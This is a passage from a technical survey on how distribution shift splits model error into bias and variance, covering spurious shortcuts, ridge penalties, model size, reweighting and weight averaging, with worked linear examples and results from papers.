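$$\text{Error}_q = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\bigl[(g_q(x)-\bar f(x))^2\bigr] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}_D f_D(x)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\bigl[\sigma_q^2(x)\bigr].$$

The training runs still use data from the training distribution, so the average prediction and the variance at each input do not depend on $q$. A shift can therefore change the overall variance only by changing how often each input occurs. It can change the bias in the same way, and also by changing the correct answer for a given input, which is why $g$ now has the subscript $q$.

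Similar decompositions exist for classification and for cross-entropy. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) uses one to study the failures of AI models and reports "error-incoherence", the proportion of the error that comes from variance.

### When the shortcut adds variance

In a simple example, a core feature $c$ and a shortcut $s$ each have mean 0 and variance 1. The label is $c$ plus noise of variance 1. The correlation between $c$ and $s$ is +0.9 in training and −0.9 at test. A linear model learns the weights $w_c$ and $w_s$ from 100 training examples. The correct weights are $w_c = 1$ and $w_s = 0$ under both distributions.

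Least squares estimates these weights correctly on average, so it has no bias on either distribution. In individual fits, though, each weight has a standard deviation of about 0.23, and the two errors tend to have opposite signs because $c$ and $s$ are nearly interchangeable in training. For example, a fit with weights of 0.77 and 0.23 has an excess error (expected squared error beyond the label noise) of only 0.011 on the training distribution, where the two features usually agree, but 0.20 on the shifted distribution, where they usually disagree.

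Ridge regression adds a penalty $\lambda(w_c^2+w_s^2)$ to the mean squared training error, which shrinks the weights. It acts separately on two combinations of the features, $(c+s)/\sqrt2$ and $(c-s)/\sqrt2$, whose training variances $d$ are 1.9 and 0.1. For the fitted weight on each combination,

$$\text{squared bias} = \frac12\left(\frac{\lambda}{d+\lambda}\right)^2, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{d}{n(d+\lambda)^2}.$$

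The excess error is the sum of these terms, each multiplied by its combination's variance in the test data. Setting $\lambda=0$ gives least squares. Reversing the correlation swaps the variances of the two combinations, so errors along $c-s$ count 19 times as much in the test data as they did in training.

| Method | Bias², training | Variance, training | Total, training | Bias², shifted | Variance, shifted | Total, shifted |
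|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.191 | 0.191 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.017 | 0.018 | 0.026 | 0.132 | 0.159 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.012 | 0.026 | 0.238 | 0.048 | 0.286 |
| Core feature alone | 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Some totals differ from the sum of their parts because of rounding. The formulas treat the variances and correlation in the training sample as equal to the true ones. For normally distributed features, the exact least-squares figures are 0.021 and 0.196.

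A penalty of 0.02 moves the average weights to 0.91 and 0.08, which adds a little bias but removes more variance. It is the best penalty for both distributions, though only because the example is symmetric. A penalty of 0.1 moves the average weights to 0.73 and 0.23. Compared with least squares, this raises the excess error by 0.006 on the training distribution and by 0.095 on the shifted one. With this penalty, variance accounts for 44% of the excess error on the training distribution but 17% on the shifted one.

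Using the core feature alone works best because the restriction $w_s=0$ is true, so imposing it removes variance without adding bias. More data would also help, since the variance of least squares falls in proportion to $1/n$. With 1,000 examples, the excess error of least squares on the shifted data would be about 0.019.

### When the shortcut adds bias

Now suppose the model cannot observe $c$ directly. It sees a measurement $m = c + u$, where $u$ is noise of variance 1, along with the same shortcut $s$. Training data are unlimited. The least-squares weights solve

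$$\begin{pmatrix}2 & 0.9\\ 0.9 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}w_m\\ w_s\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\ 0.9\end{pmatrix},$$

which gives $w_m = 0.19/1.19 \approx 0.16$ and $w_s = 0.90/1.19 \approx 0.76$. The shortcut gets most of the weight because in training it is the better guide to $c$. Only 19% of its variance is unrelated to $c$, compared with half of the variance of $m$.

If $\rho$ is the correlation between $c$ and $s$ in the test data, the error beyond the label noise is

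$$(1-w_m)^2 + w_m^2 + w_s^2 - 2\rho\,(1-w_m)\,w_s.$$

The least-squares model has an error of 0.16 for $\rho=0.9$ and 2.45 for $\rho=-0.9$. On the shifted data, it does much worse than a model that always predicts zero, which has an error of 1. A model that uses only $m$ gives it a weight of 0.5 and has an error of 0.50 on both distributions.

With unlimited data, every training run produces the same weights, so the variance is zero and more data cannot reduce the error. Even the best predictor for the shifted data, with weights of 0.16 and −0.76, would have an error of about 0.16, because $c$ cannot be computed exactly from $m$ and $s$. The other 2.29 of the 2.45 is squared bias, which comes entirely from giving the shortcut a weight with the wrong sign.

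Dropping the shortcut now adds a squared bias of 0.34 on the training distribution, where the shortcut was informative. Dropping it gives lower error than least squares only if the test correlation falls below about 0.63.

The two examples differ in whether the shortcut carries information about the label that the observed core feature lacks. If the model receives $c$ itself, $s$ adds nothing, and this becomes clear with a large enough sample. But $s$ does improve predictions on the training distribution if the model receives only $m$. Colored MNIST is like the second case, because its colours carry information about the flipped labels that the digits' shapes do not.

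### Correlation shift as bias, diversity shift as variance

Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022) analysed how the two kinds of distribution shift affect the decomposition in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. In their analysis, correlation shift raises the bias and diversity shift raises the variance.

Let $f_S$ be the correct labelling in the training distribution and $f_T$ the correct labelling in the test distribution, with no label noise in either. On inputs that occur in both, the error of the average model is $f_T-\bar f = (f_T-f_S)+(f_S-\bar f)$. If the average model is nearly right on every input that the training distribution can produce, then $f_S-\bar f$ is negligible. The squared bias on the test distribution is then approximately

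$$\underbrace{\int_{\text{shared inputs}} (f_T-f_S)^2\, q(x)\,dx}_{\text{correlation shift}} \;+\; \underbrace{\int_{\text{new inputs}} (f_T-\bar f)^2\, q(x)\,dx}_{\text{support mismatch}}.$$

The new inputs need a separate term because the training distribution does not define labels for them. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) identifies the same problem in earlier theories of distribution shift, in which a change in the relation between inputs and labels is ill-defined where the training and test inputs do not overlap.

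For the variance, Ramé and colleagues treated a very wide network as a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which predictions at similar inputs are similar. Let $K(x,x')$ measure how similar the network treats two inputs as being, and let $\kappa$ be the similarity of a training input to itself. If different training inputs are barely similar to one another, the variance is approximately

$$\operatorname{Var} f(x) \approx K(x,x)-\frac{1}{\kappa}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K(x,x_i)^2.$$

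Training inputs close to $x$ constrain the prediction there and reduce its variance. Far from the training data, the sum is small, so predictions can differ between runs. The formula contains no labels, and its average over a test set grows with a standard measure of distance between the training and test inputs.

These results depend on strong assumptions. Both use squared error, and the variance result requires an extremely wide network whose training inputs all have the same $\kappa$. It also holds the dataset and the starting weights fixed, although random starting weights are a major source of disagreement between runs. The bias result assumes there is no label noise, but Colored MNIST has a lot of it.

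The two linear examples fit the pattern if we consider the whole input. When the input contains both $c$ and $s$, its relation to the label stays the same and only the distribution of inputs changes. This is a diversity shift, and all the error of least squares is variance. When the input contains $m$ and $s$, the expected label for a given pair of values changes. This is a correlation shift, and the error it causes is bias. *OoD-Bench* instead measures how a spurious feature relates to the label. Applied to $s$ alone, its measure would show a correlation shift in both examples.

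This ambiguity matters for Waterbirds. The bird determines the label in both training and test images, so there is no correlation shift if we consider whole images, even though the relation between background and label changes. The simplified formula would then predict bias only on new kinds of images. But a ResNet-50 misclassified 40% of the test images in its worst group, even though the training set included images of that kind.

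The gap comes from assuming that the average model is right on every possible training input, including rare ones. A fuller version of the formula adds a term for the average model's errors on training inputs, weighted by how often those inputs occur at test. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training set but almost 12% of a test set with the same share of waterbirds and evenly split backgrounds, so errors on them count about ten times as much at test as in training. How much of the error on this group is bias depends on how consistently retrained networks misclassify the same images.

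*GRIT* (2025) instead divides the risk into the error on the training distribution, a part due to a change in which core features occur, and a part due to a change in the spurious features. The bound on the last part separates the size of the shift from the predictor's sensitivity to the spurious features. In the linear examples, that sensitivity is the size of $w_s$, which a training method can reduce without knowing the test distribution.

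### What averaging can remove

Averaging the predictions of $M$ models, each from the same kind of training run, gives an expected squared error of

$$\text{bias}^2 + \frac{1}{M}\,\text{variance} + \frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{covariance},$$

plus any label noise. The covariance measures how far two models deviate from the average prediction in the same direction. It is zero for fully independent runs and equals the variance if all the models are identical. The bias is the same for any number of models.

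For example, averaging ten least-squares fits from separate samples of 100 would cut the excess error in the first linear example from 0.191 to about 0.019. Ten fits to the same sample would be identical, so averaging them would not reduce the error. In the second example, averaging any number of models would leave the error at 2.45, because they all rely on the shortcut in the same way.

Averaging predictions is expensive because every model has to process every input. Ramé and colleagues instead averaged the models' weights, which produces a single network. If the weights are close together, that network's predictions approximate the average prediction, because the first-order differences cancel. Their method, diverse weight averaging (DiWA), works as follows:

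1. Start from a network pretrained on ImageNet and train only its final layer.
2. Fine-tune the whole network in many separate runs from this common starting point, varying the learning rate, weight decay, dropout, data order and image augmentations.
3. Average the weights of all the runs. Alternatively, go through the runs in order of validation accuracy and include each one only if it does not lower the validation accuracy of the average.

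Starting the training runs from the same weights and using moderate settings keeps the models' weights close enough to average. With extreme settings, the averaged model could perform worse than the individual models. Models from separate runs made more varied predictions than checkpoints from a single run, and averaging helped more when the predictions were more varied.

The researchers tested DiWA on DomainBed, a benchmark whose datasets combine images from several sources. Each source serves in turn as the test set. PACS, for instance, contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. The table shows accuracy in percent for versions that all used the first step above.

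| Dataset | Single model (ERM) | Average of 20 | Average of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.9 | 88.7 | 89.0 |
| VLCS | 78.1 | 78.4 | 78.6 |
| OfficeHome | 69.4 | 72.1 | 72.8 |
| TerraIncognita | 50.4 | 51.4 | 51.9 |
| DomainNet | 44.3 | 47.4 | 47.7 |
| Mean | 65.6 | 67.6 | 68.0 |

Diversity shift dominates in these datasets. Using a ResNet-18, Ye and colleagues estimated a diversity shift of 0.56 to 0.97 for PACS, depending on the test source and the run, and almost no correlation shift. For Colored MNIST, by contrast, they estimated almost no diversity shift and a correlation shift of 0.58 to 0.68. These estimates are rough. They come from training a network to tell the training and test distributions apart and then estimating densities from its features, and some runs with other networks put the diversity shift of PACS above 1, its theoretical maximum.

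Averaging models did not improve accuracy on Colored MNIST. When the test set reversed the colours, accuracy was 10.3% for a single model, 10.6% for an average of 20 and 10.3% for an average of 60. A rule based only on colour would score 10%. Choosing models by their accuracy on the test distribution raised the single model to 21.5%, but the average of 20 stayed at 10.6%. Some checkpoints evidently relied less on colour than others, so selecting among them could help in a way that averaging them uniformly could not. Invariant risk minimisation, a method for finding predictors that work equally well in every training environment, reached 58.5% with the same kind of selection.

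The theory predicts this contrast, but the gains on DomainBed are modest. Averaging 60 models reduced the mean error rate from 34.4% to 32.0%, removing about 7% of the errors. This figure does not measure variance directly, because accuracy is not squared error, but it suggests that most mistakes are common to all the runs, even under diversity shift. This may be partly because the runs share their pretraining and much of their training data, which keeps the covariance high.

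Weight averaging may instead work because it finds flat minima, regions where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. Ramé and colleagues tested this explanation with sharpness-aware minimisation, which seeks flat minima directly. On one OfficeHome test source, it raised a single model's accuracy from 62.9% to 63.5% but lowered the accuracy of a weight average of 20 models from 67.3% to 66.7%. Checkpoints from a run with this method were also less varied, which favours the variance explanation. However, the differences in accuracy are small, and the 62.9% figure has a margin of 1.3 points.

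### Models that learn different shortcuts

Averaging models can help even when they rely on shortcuts, as long as the shortcuts differ. In *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) give the example of classifying dogs, cows and camels. One model uses the animal's shape and the background, and the other uses its shape and its fur. In the training data, cows stood on grass and camels had brown fur. If both models then see a dog with brown fur standing on grass, the background pushes the first towards "cow" and the fur pushes the second towards "camel". Their average can still favour "dog", because the dog's shape supports that label in both models, while each wrong label gets support from only one.

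| | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model using shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Model using shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The average of the two models is right even though each model is wrong, because the shape supports the same answer in both models, while the shortcuts support different wrong answers and dilute each other. In a version with more features, each model uses two core features and three spurious ones, with no features shared between models. A single model fails outright when all three of its spurious features point to the same wrong class. The average of two models fails outright only when at least five of their six spurious features do.

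To test this, Lin and colleagues built MultiColorMNIST, in which each digit comes with 32 coloured patches. Every patch matches the label in training, but at test time each patch takes a random colour with probability $p$. For $p=0.7$, two separately trained networks scored 71.1% and 71.8%, and averaging their predictions gave 78.6%. For $p=0.9$, the networks scored 26.0% and 26.6%, and averaging gave 29.3%. In a version with only one patch, both networks learned the same shortcut and averaging helped little.

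These results are consistent with the decomposition, although they seem to contradict the claim that averaging cannot help with correlation shift. Networks that rely on different patches disagree when the patches conflict, and that disagreement is variance. At the level of whole images, the shift is also partly a diversity shift, because images with conflicting patches never occur in training. The benefit of averaging depends on whether the runs disagree, which the type of shift predicts only roughly. Some methods therefore deliberately train models to disagree.

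A similar effect occurs with natural images. Averaging the weights of the pretrained image model CLIP with those of a version fine-tuned on ImageNet produced a model that correctly classified many images both had misclassified. Across five variants of ImageNet, average accuracy was 58.1% for the pretrained model, 53.8% for the fine-tuned one and 63.0% for the combination. Overconfidence limits the gain, because a model that is much more confident than the other dominates the average. On one variant, the fine-tuned model was right 37% of the time, but its average confidence was above 70%. Fine-tuning with label smoothing and mixup, two standard methods for reducing overconfidence, raised the combination's accuracy to 64.9%.

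### Bias and variance measured on corrupted images

DomainBed accuracies give only indirect evidence about bias and variance. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, measured both terms for image classifiers. They split the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10 into two random halves and trained a ResNet-34 on each. If $f_1(x)$ and $f_2(x)$ are the two networks' predicted probabilities for the ten classes, an unbiased estimate of the variance at $x$ is

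$$\tfrac12\,\lVert f_1(x)-f_2(x)\rVert^2.$$

The factor of one half is needed because the difference between two independent predictions has twice the variance of a single prediction. The researchers repeated this for three random splits, using six networks in total, and subtracted the variance from the total squared error to get the squared bias. Any label noise therefore counts as bias. Separate estimates on two parts of the data differed by about 0.6% for bias and 3% for variance.

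They then tested the same networks on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 types of corruption to the test photographs, including noise, blur and weather effects. Bias and variance both rose, but bias accounted for most of the increase in error. Deeper networks had lower bias and higher variance than shallower ones on both clean and corrupted images. The difference in bias was larger, so the deeper networks did better overall.

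Corruption changes how images look but not their labels, so it is a diversity shift. The rule that diversity shift appears as variance would suggest a different result. The support-mismatch term may explain this, since networks can also agree on a wrong answer for a kind of image that none of them has seen. If so, averaging retrained networks would remove only a small part of the error on corrupted images.

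However, corrupting an image does not reverse the correlation between an object and its background. A blurred photograph of a ship still shows the sea, so a network that relies on the sea may still get the answer right. The CIFAR-10-C measurements therefore do not show how the error from a shortcut divides into bias and variance. That would require retraining networks on data with a known shortcut, such as Waterbirds, and estimating both terms for each group.

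Test sets that combine correlation shift and diversity shift are harder to interpret. *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* (2023) varied the strength of a spurious correlation in training data drawn from ImageNet classes and skin-lesion images. Changing that strength affected performance less when the test images also came from new subclasses or other collections. A test set from a new hospital could therefore understate how much a model relies on a shortcut, because the images differ in other ways too.

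## How regularisation and model size change reliance on shortcuts

Practitioners usually choose penalty strength and model size by error on held-out data. Those data contain the same shortcuts as the training data, so the chosen settings may work poorly on a shifted distribution. Exact results exist for linear models and some closely related models, but they depend heavily on whether training weights all examples equally and whether the model is large enough to fit them all.

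### The penalty with the lowest ordinary test error

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, measure reliance on a shortcut by swapping the core feature. Take a picture of a boat on blue water, replace the boat with an unrelated object, and check whether the model's output still correlates with the original label. Let $c$ be the core part of the input, $s$ the spurious part, $y$ the label and $\tilde c$ a new core part that is independent of everything else. The measure is

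$$\mathcal{C} = \operatorname{Cov}\bigl(f(\tilde c, s),\, y\bigr).$$

A model that ignores $s$ has $\mathcal{C}=0$. If $\mathcal{C}$ is positive, the background alone pushes the output towards the label it usually accompanies.

In their linear setting, the label is a weighted sum of the core features plus noise. With no penalty and more examples than features, least squares gives the weights

$$\hat\theta = \theta^* + (Z^\top Z)^{-1}Z^\top\varepsilon,$$

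where $\theta^*$ holds the true weights, which are zero on $s$, $Z$ holds the training inputs and $\varepsilon$ the label noise. The last term averages to zero over the noise, so $\mathcal{C}$ is zero on average. A single fit can still put some weight on the shortcut by chance.

A ridge penalty $\lambda$ changes this because it shrinks weights unevenly. It hardly affects directions in which the training data vary a lot, and strongly shrinks directions in which they vary little. When $c$ and $s$ are correlated, their difference varies little, yet only that difference can tell the two apart. The penalty therefore moves weight from $c$ to $s$. For the earlier two-feature example with a correlation of 0.9,

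$$\mathcal{C}(\lambda) = \frac{0.81\,\lambda}{(1+\lambda)^2-0.81}.$$

This rises from zero to a peak of 0.28 at $\lambda\approx0.44$ and then falls. Ordinary test error in that example was lowest at $\lambda=0.02$, well within the rising part.

Bombari and Mondelli proved that this holds more generally. They assume normally distributed inputs, core features that are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and enough examples per feature. The penalty that minimises ordinary test loss then lies in an interval where $\mathcal{C}$ is positive and still increasing. The shortcut partly makes up for the shrunken core weights, which helps as long as the correlation holds. On synthetic data and coloured handwritten digits, test loss fell while $\mathcal{C}$ rose over a range of penalties around 0.1.

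A higher $\mathcal{C}$ does not always mean a higher error on shifted data. In the two-feature example, the penalty of 0.02 was also best for the reversed distribution. A small penalty reduces the harm from fits that rely on the shortcut by chance, but $\mathcal{C}$ does not include this harm because it averages over the noise in this analysis.

The theory also suggests why simple features make good shortcuts. If the pixels of a background vary together, most of the variance lies in a few directions, and a ridge penalty shrinks those directions least. Bombari and Mondelli tested this on CIFAR-10 pictures of boats and trucks by whitening the backgrounds, which spreads their variance more evenly across directions. With the penalty fixed, more whitening reduced $\mathcal{C}$ and raised the ordinary test loss.

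### The hidden penalty in wide models

The least-squares result might suggest that switching off the penalty removes the shortcut. But when Bombari and Mondelli trained a wide two-layer network with almost no penalty, it still relied on the colour of the digits and the background of the boats. They explain this with a random-features model, which is a network whose hidden layer keeps its random starting weights $v_j$ while training changes only the output weights $\theta_j$:

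$$f(z) = \sum_{j=1}^{p}\theta_j\,\phi(v_j\cdot z).$$

The activation function $\phi$ has a linear part of strength $\mu_1$ and a nonlinear remainder of strength $\tilde\mu$. Let the input have $2d$ coordinates. If there are many more hidden units than examples, the similarity between training inputs $z_i$ and $z_k$ in the hidden layer is approximately

$$\frac1p\sum_{j}\phi(v_j\cdot z_i)\,\phi(v_j\cdot z_k) \approx \frac{\mu_1^2}{2d}\,z_i\cdot z_k + \tilde\mu^2\,\mathbf 1[i=k].$$

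The nonlinear remainder adds a constant to each input's similarity with itself and almost nothing to its similarity with other inputs. A ridge penalty does exactly the same thing. The wide model therefore makes nearly the same predictions as linear regression with the penalty

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \frac{2d}{\mu_1^2}\left(\frac{\tilde\mu^2}{n} + \frac{\lambda}{p}\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of examples. This stays positive even when the explicit penalty $\lambda$ is zero, so the model uses the shortcut. In a simulation with 800 input coordinates and 2,000 examples, the common activation function tanh gave an effective penalty of about 0.05 and a clearly positive $\mathcal{C}$. A nearly linear activation gave about 0.005, and $\mathcal{C}$ was close to zero.

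The theorem applies only to networks with a frozen hidden layer. Ordinary networks learn new features, and the theorem cannot account for shortcuts that depend on this learning.

### Model size under reweighted training

All these results concern ERM, which counts every example equally. A common remedy for shortcuts is to divide each example's loss by its group's share of the training data, so that all groups count equally. In Waterbirds, one waterbird on land then counts as much as 62 landbirds on land.

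In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found that this remedy fails in large models. For CelebA, they trained ResNet-10 models with widths from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they passed the images through a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18 and fitted a logistic regression on up to 10,000 random features of its output. They also built a synthetic dataset. The table shows error on the worst group, in percent.

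| Dataset | Reweighted, best small model | Reweighted, zero training error | ERM, any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6 | over 60 | over 50 |
| Waterbirds | 26.6 | 42.4 or more | about 44 |
| Synthetic | 28.5 | about 55 | over 48 |

The best small models could not fit all their training data. On CelebA, the network of width 1 misclassified 12.4% of the training examples in its worst group. Average test error fell as model size increased on all three datasets, so anyone selecting by average error alone would have chosen a large model.

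Under ERM, increasing model size did not hurt the worst group, which did badly at every size. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) confirmed this for several families of image and language models in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*. Larger networks trained from scratch did no worse on the worst group than smaller ones, and larger pretrained networks did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. A pretrained ResNet-152 had about 18% lower worst-group error on Waterbirds than a ResNet-18. The case against large models therefore applies to reweighted training that continues until the model fits every example.

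Theoretical results on model size are also mixed. In *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022) studied regression on two groups with the same inputs but different relations between input and label. Increasing a random-features model beyond the size needed to fit the data always reduced the minority group's error, but doing the same with a plain linear model increased that error when there was little noise. Neither model had a spurious feature it could use to tell the groups apart, so these results are only indirectly about shortcuts.

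### Memorising fewer examples

Sagawa and colleagues propose that training a large model favours whichever solution requires less memorising. They show how this can favour the shortcut using 3,000 synthetic training examples, 300 of which are exceptions to the shortcut. The core and spurious parts of each example have 100 noisy coordinates each, but the noise variance is 100 times higher in the core coordinates. Averaging the spurious coordinates identifies the spurious attribute almost perfectly, while averaging the core coordinates gives the wrong label for about 16% of examples.

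A model that uses the shortcut must memorise the 300 exceptions, while one that uses the core feature must memorise roughly 480 examples that it would otherwise misclassify because of noise. In high dimensions, each memorised example adds a similar amount to the squared size of the weights, so using the shortcut requires smaller weights. Nagarajan and colleagues' geometric skew involves a similar comparison of weight sizes, but here the core feature requires larger weights because it is noisy.

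If this explanation is right, the majority's share of the data and the noise in the features should both affect whether increasing model size is harmful, and simulations supported this. When the exceptions made up half the data, large models had lower worst-group error than small ones. Increasing model size was harmful only when the spurious feature was at least as informative as the core feature, and the harm disappeared when the researchers replaced the spurious feature with pure noise.

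Sagawa and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a linear model with extra noise coordinates that it can use to memorise training examples. If fewer than about one example in 2,000 is an exception to the shortcut and the shortcut feature is clean enough, a sufficiently large model misclassifies at least two-thirds of its worst group. Without the extra coordinates, reweighted training can keep this error below a quarter. The theory assumes that the core feature is noisier than the shortcut, which may not be true of real images. They suggest that a model could also favour the shortcut because the core feature is more complex.

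### Discarding data and enlarging margins

Reweighting fails in large models because its effect fades as the margins grow. For the exponential loss, multiplying an example's loss by $q$ gives

$$q\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-\ln q)},$$

which is the same as reducing its margin $m$ by $\ln q$. A weight of 62 corresponds to a reduction of only 4.1. That matters in a small model, whose margins stay limited. In a model that can separate the training data, gradient descent pushes every margin towards infinity, and a fixed difference of 4.1 becomes negligible. Training approaches the same maximum-margin classifier with or without the weights.

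Discarding majority examples works better because it changes how many examples a model has to memorise under each solution. If we cut the synthetic data to 150 examples per group, a model that relies on the shortcut still has to memorise 300 exceptions, but one that relies on the core feature has to memorise only about 95. On CelebA, balancing the groups meant discarding 96.6% of the training data. A large network trained on the rest had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best small network trained on all the data with reweighting had a worst-group error of 25.6% and an average error of 11.3%.

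Another solution keeps all the data but requires larger margins for the exceptions. Unlike the fixed difference from reweighting, a ratio between margins does not fade during training. Lai and Muthukumar (2024), in *Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error*, derived upper and lower bounds for linear models that fit such margins exactly. Let $n_+$ and $n_-$ be the numbers of majority and minority examples, $n$ their total, $d$ the number of features and $R$ the total signal strength. If the core and spurious signals are about equally strong, the error on a group with $n_b$ examples is roughly

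$$\exp\left(-C\,\frac{R^2 n_b^2}{d\,n}\right)\ \text{with equal margins,}\qquad \exp\left(-C\,\frac{R^2 n_+n_-}{d\,n}\right)\ \text{with margins proportional to } 1/n_b,$$

where $C$ stands for constants that the analysis does not determine. With 190 majority and 10 minority examples, changing from equal to adjusted margins makes the minority's exponent 19 times as large and the majority's 19 times as small. Robustness therefore comes at the cost of average accuracy. Adding a ridge penalty changes only the constants, although it did reduce worst-group error in simulations. The proof requires far more features than examples, with $d$ growing faster than $n^2$.

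Ordinary loss weights do work if the model cannot separate the data, but they may have to be larger than usual. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, calculated the best weight for a rare class when the number of features is a fraction $\delta$ of the number of examples. For normally distributed classes, squared-error loss and a minority share of $\pi$, the weight is

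$$\rho = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} + \left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi-\delta}.$$

The usual weight is the first term alone, which is 4 for a minority share of 20%. With one feature for every five examples, the best weight is 7. In one synthetic setting, the formulas give an error of 5.5% on both classes with this weight and 9.1% after discarding majority data. Discarding is worse here because it leaves fewer examples per feature. If $\delta$ reaches $2\pi$, no finite weight can equalise the two errors. The analysis covers rare classes rather than spurious features, though the framework also allows weights for groups.

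### Opposite effects of a penalty

Bombari and Mondelli found that a regularisation penalty increases reliance on the shortcut. In a different setting, Sagawa and colleagues found that a strong penalty lowers worst-group error in large reweighted models.

| | Bombari and Mondelli | Sagawa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Every example counts equally | Every group counts equally |
| Model size | Fewer weights than examples | Large enough to fit every example |
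| Quantity measured | Covariance of output and label after a swap | Share of the worst group misclassified |
| Effect of a larger penalty | Reliance rises from zero, then falls | Error falls, up to a point |

Whether regularisation helps probably depends most on the training objective. When Sagawa and colleagues applied a strong penalty to large models trained with empirical risk minimisation (ERM), worst-group error stayed the same or rose. Only the reweighted models improved, and they did best when the penalty was strong enough to stop them from fitting all their training data. This makes sense if the penalty works by keeping the margins small, so that the group weights still affect what the model learns.

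Reweighting also removes the correlation that leads a penalty to move weight to the shortcut. If reweighting reduced the correlation in the two-feature example from 0.9 to zero, the penalty would still shrink the core weight but would move none of it to the shortcut.

The choice of measure matters too. $\mathcal{C}$ falls towards zero under a very large penalty simply because all the model's outputs become small. A classifier's accuracy depends only on the sign of its output, so what matters is the ratio between the two weights. In the two-feature example, this is

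$$\frac{w_s}{w_c} = \frac{0.9\,\lambda}{0.19+\lambda}.$$

The ratio rises from 0.09 at a penalty of 0.02 to 0.63 at the peak of $\mathcal{C}$ and 0.88 at a penalty of 10, where $\mathcal{C}$ has fallen to 0.07. By this measure, a stronger penalty under ERM always increases reliance on the shortcut.

Even with reweighting, a penalty did not always stop larger models from doing worse than smaller ones. On CelebA, a small network still had the lowest worst-group error under a penalty 1,000 times the default, but on Waterbirds, larger models did better once the penalty was strong.

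### When the best penalty is negative

A negative ridge penalty enlarges weights instead of shrinking them. This can help if the weights have already been shrunk too much. When there are twice as many features as examples, and the features are uncorrelated with equal variance, the smallest weights that fit the data are on average half the true weights. This happens because the examples span only half of the dimensions of the feature space.

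Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, worked out when undoing some of this shrinkage pays off on shifted data. They first considered covariate shift, a change in the inputs alone. With fewer features than examples, the best penalty is never negative. With more features than examples, it can be. Let $\phi$ be the number of features per example, $v$ the variance of the test inputs along the direction of the true weights, $\bar v$ their average variance over all directions, and SNR the squared size of the true weights divided by the noise variance. If the training features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the best penalty is negative when

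$$\frac{v}{\bar v} > 1 + \frac{1}{\text{SNR}}\left(\frac{\phi}{\phi-1}\right)^3.$$

Enlarging the weights also enlarges their noise, so it is worthwhile only when the signal is strong enough and the test inputs vary enough along the true weights. With two features per example, that variation must be 8% above average at an SNR of 100 and nine times the average at an SNR of 1.

The relation between inputs and label can also change while the inputs stay the same. The best penalty can then be negative even with fewer features than examples. For instance, this happens when there is little label noise and the true weights on the test data are twice those on the training data. A reversed shortcut instead raises the best penalty, as in the earlier example with a noisy core measurement, because the shortcut's learned weight has the wrong sign for the test data and shrinking it helps.

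Patil and colleagues also found that the best penalty could be negative on MNIST when they shifted the test set by removing some digits. The best penalty was 1.03 with all the digits, 0.48 without the 4s, zero without the 3s and 4s, and −0.48 without the 2s, 3s and 4s. Finding these values requires knowing the error on the shifted data. This isn't necessary if the true weights are random and favour no direction, because the best penalty is then $\phi/\text{SNR}$ under any covariate shift, and tuning on ordinary held-out data can find it.

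In *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021) found a similar result for random-features models. In the infinite-width limit, the best penalty does not depend on the covariate shift, and it can be negative because the nonlinear features already act as a penalty. Larger models were also more robust to covariate shift, unlike Sagawa and colleagues' reweighted classifiers. But this theory assumes the true weights are random and equally spread over all directions, so no input feature acts as a shortcut.

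Noise in the inputs can also supply more shrinkage than a model needs. According to *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024), the best explicit penalty is the total amount needed minus what the noise already supplies, so it can be negative. But the formula for the weights breaks down once a negative penalty cancels the smallest variance in the training data, which limits how negative the penalty can be. *Beyond Negative-Ridge Endpoints* (2026) describes cases where this limit prevents a negative penalty from undoing all the unwanted shrinkage, and proposes a form of gradient descent, stopped after a finite time, that can undo all of it.

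### The cost of deleting a spurious feature

*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) showed that deleting a spurious feature from the input can raise the error of an overparameterised model, even when the core features determine the label exactly and the deletion loses no information about the label. This happens because the deletion changes which solution has the smallest weights.

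Their smallest example has two core features and one spurious feature:

$$y = 2z_1+2z_2, \qquad s = z_1+\alpha z_2.$$

The only training example has $z_1=1$, $z_2=0$, $s=1$ and $y=2$. Without $s$, the smallest weights that fit are 2 on $z_1$ and 0 on $z_2$. With $s$, the smallest are 1 on $z_1$ and 1 on $s$, which have a squared size of 2 instead of 4. For a new input, the two models predict

$$\hat y_{\text{without } s} = 2z_1, \qquad \hat y_{\text{with } s} = z_1+s = 2z_1+\alpha z_2.$$

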